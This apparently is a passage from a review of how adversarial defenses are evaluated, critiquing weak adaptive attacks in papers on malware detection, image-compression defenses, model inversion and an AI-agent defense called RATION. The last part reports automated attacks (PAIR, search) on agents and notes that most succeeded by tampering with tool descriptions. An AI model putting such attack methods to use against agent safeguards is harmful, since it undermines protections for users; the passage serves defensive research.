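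Some recent papers treat adaptive evaluation as a formality, while others design an attack for the specific defense. AutoAttack often replaces such an attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular response to the 2019 guidelines, which ask for adaptive attacks among other things. AutoAttack provides variety and checks for convergence, but for an unusual defense it omits the advice that mattered most in 2020, which was to design the attack around the defense.

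A 2025 defense for malware detectors shows what a token adaptive test can look like. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports three attacks in a table of tests that supposedly use no gradients:

| Attack | Maximum queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 24.3% |
| HopSkipJump, which sees only labels | 3,000 | 18.7% |
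| BPDA with EOT | 50 | 31.5% |

The last row doesn't belong in the table, because BPDA and EOT are both ways of computing gradients. The attack in that row is also the most successful, with by far the smallest budget. The paper presents the moderate success of its strongest adaptive attempt as a sign that the defense makes attacks much harder. The fact that the gradient attack did best is mild evidence against gradient masking, but the obvious next step was to run it for longer.

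*Keep It Real* (2025) describes a more thorough test of defenses that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, had 78.7% accuracy without an attack and 78.8% under white-box PGD. A black-box attack reduced its accuracy to 48.8%, a classic sign of masked gradients. BPDA reduced it to 10.9% with the usual stand-in and to under 1% with a neural network as the stand-in. Two other defenses, which produce more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks. The attacks' success against Hyperprior showed that they could expose a weak defense of this kind, so their failure against the other two is more informative.

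Researchers in neighboring fields are learning the same lesson separately. A model inversion attack is an attempt to reconstruct a model's training images by optimizing an input against the model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers had built privacy defenses that change the gradients, then tested them using fixed attacks with fixed settings. Simple adaptations of those attacks recovered substantially more private information. The paper concludes that the field had recreated a problem already familiar from research on adversarial examples.

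Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, tested their defense for AI agents more thoroughly. It checks an agent's actions against limits drawn from the user's request and from records of similar tasks. They ran three adaptive attacks, including the search method from *The Attacker Moves Second*. The two automated attacks used knowledge of the defense and feedback from the agent's behavior. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded in one part of a benchmark:

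| Attack | No defense | RATION | RATION with an added safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks from the benchmark | 42.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Written by hand | 9.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| PAIR, an automated attack | 64.5% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Automated search | 42.2% | 15.7% | 1.2% |

The fixed attacks alone achieved less than half the success rate of the search. The handwritten attack added little, since it rarely worked even on an undefended agent. Du and colleagues also ran these attacks on seven other defenses, but they reused the versions optimized against RATION instead of adapting them to each defense. Those seven may therefore be weaker than they appear in the comparison.

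Most of the successful attacks on RATION exploited the descriptions of the agent's tools, which Du and colleagues had assumed an attacker couldn't change. They added a safeguard that restores the trusted descriptions, ran the attacks again, and reported a 1.2% success rate for both automated methods. Excluding such attacks is reasonable if the tools are trustworthy, but if they aren't, 15.7% is the more relevant figure for the original defense. The 1.2% is strong evidence only if the attacks were optimized again for the new version, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended for any defense changed after its first test.
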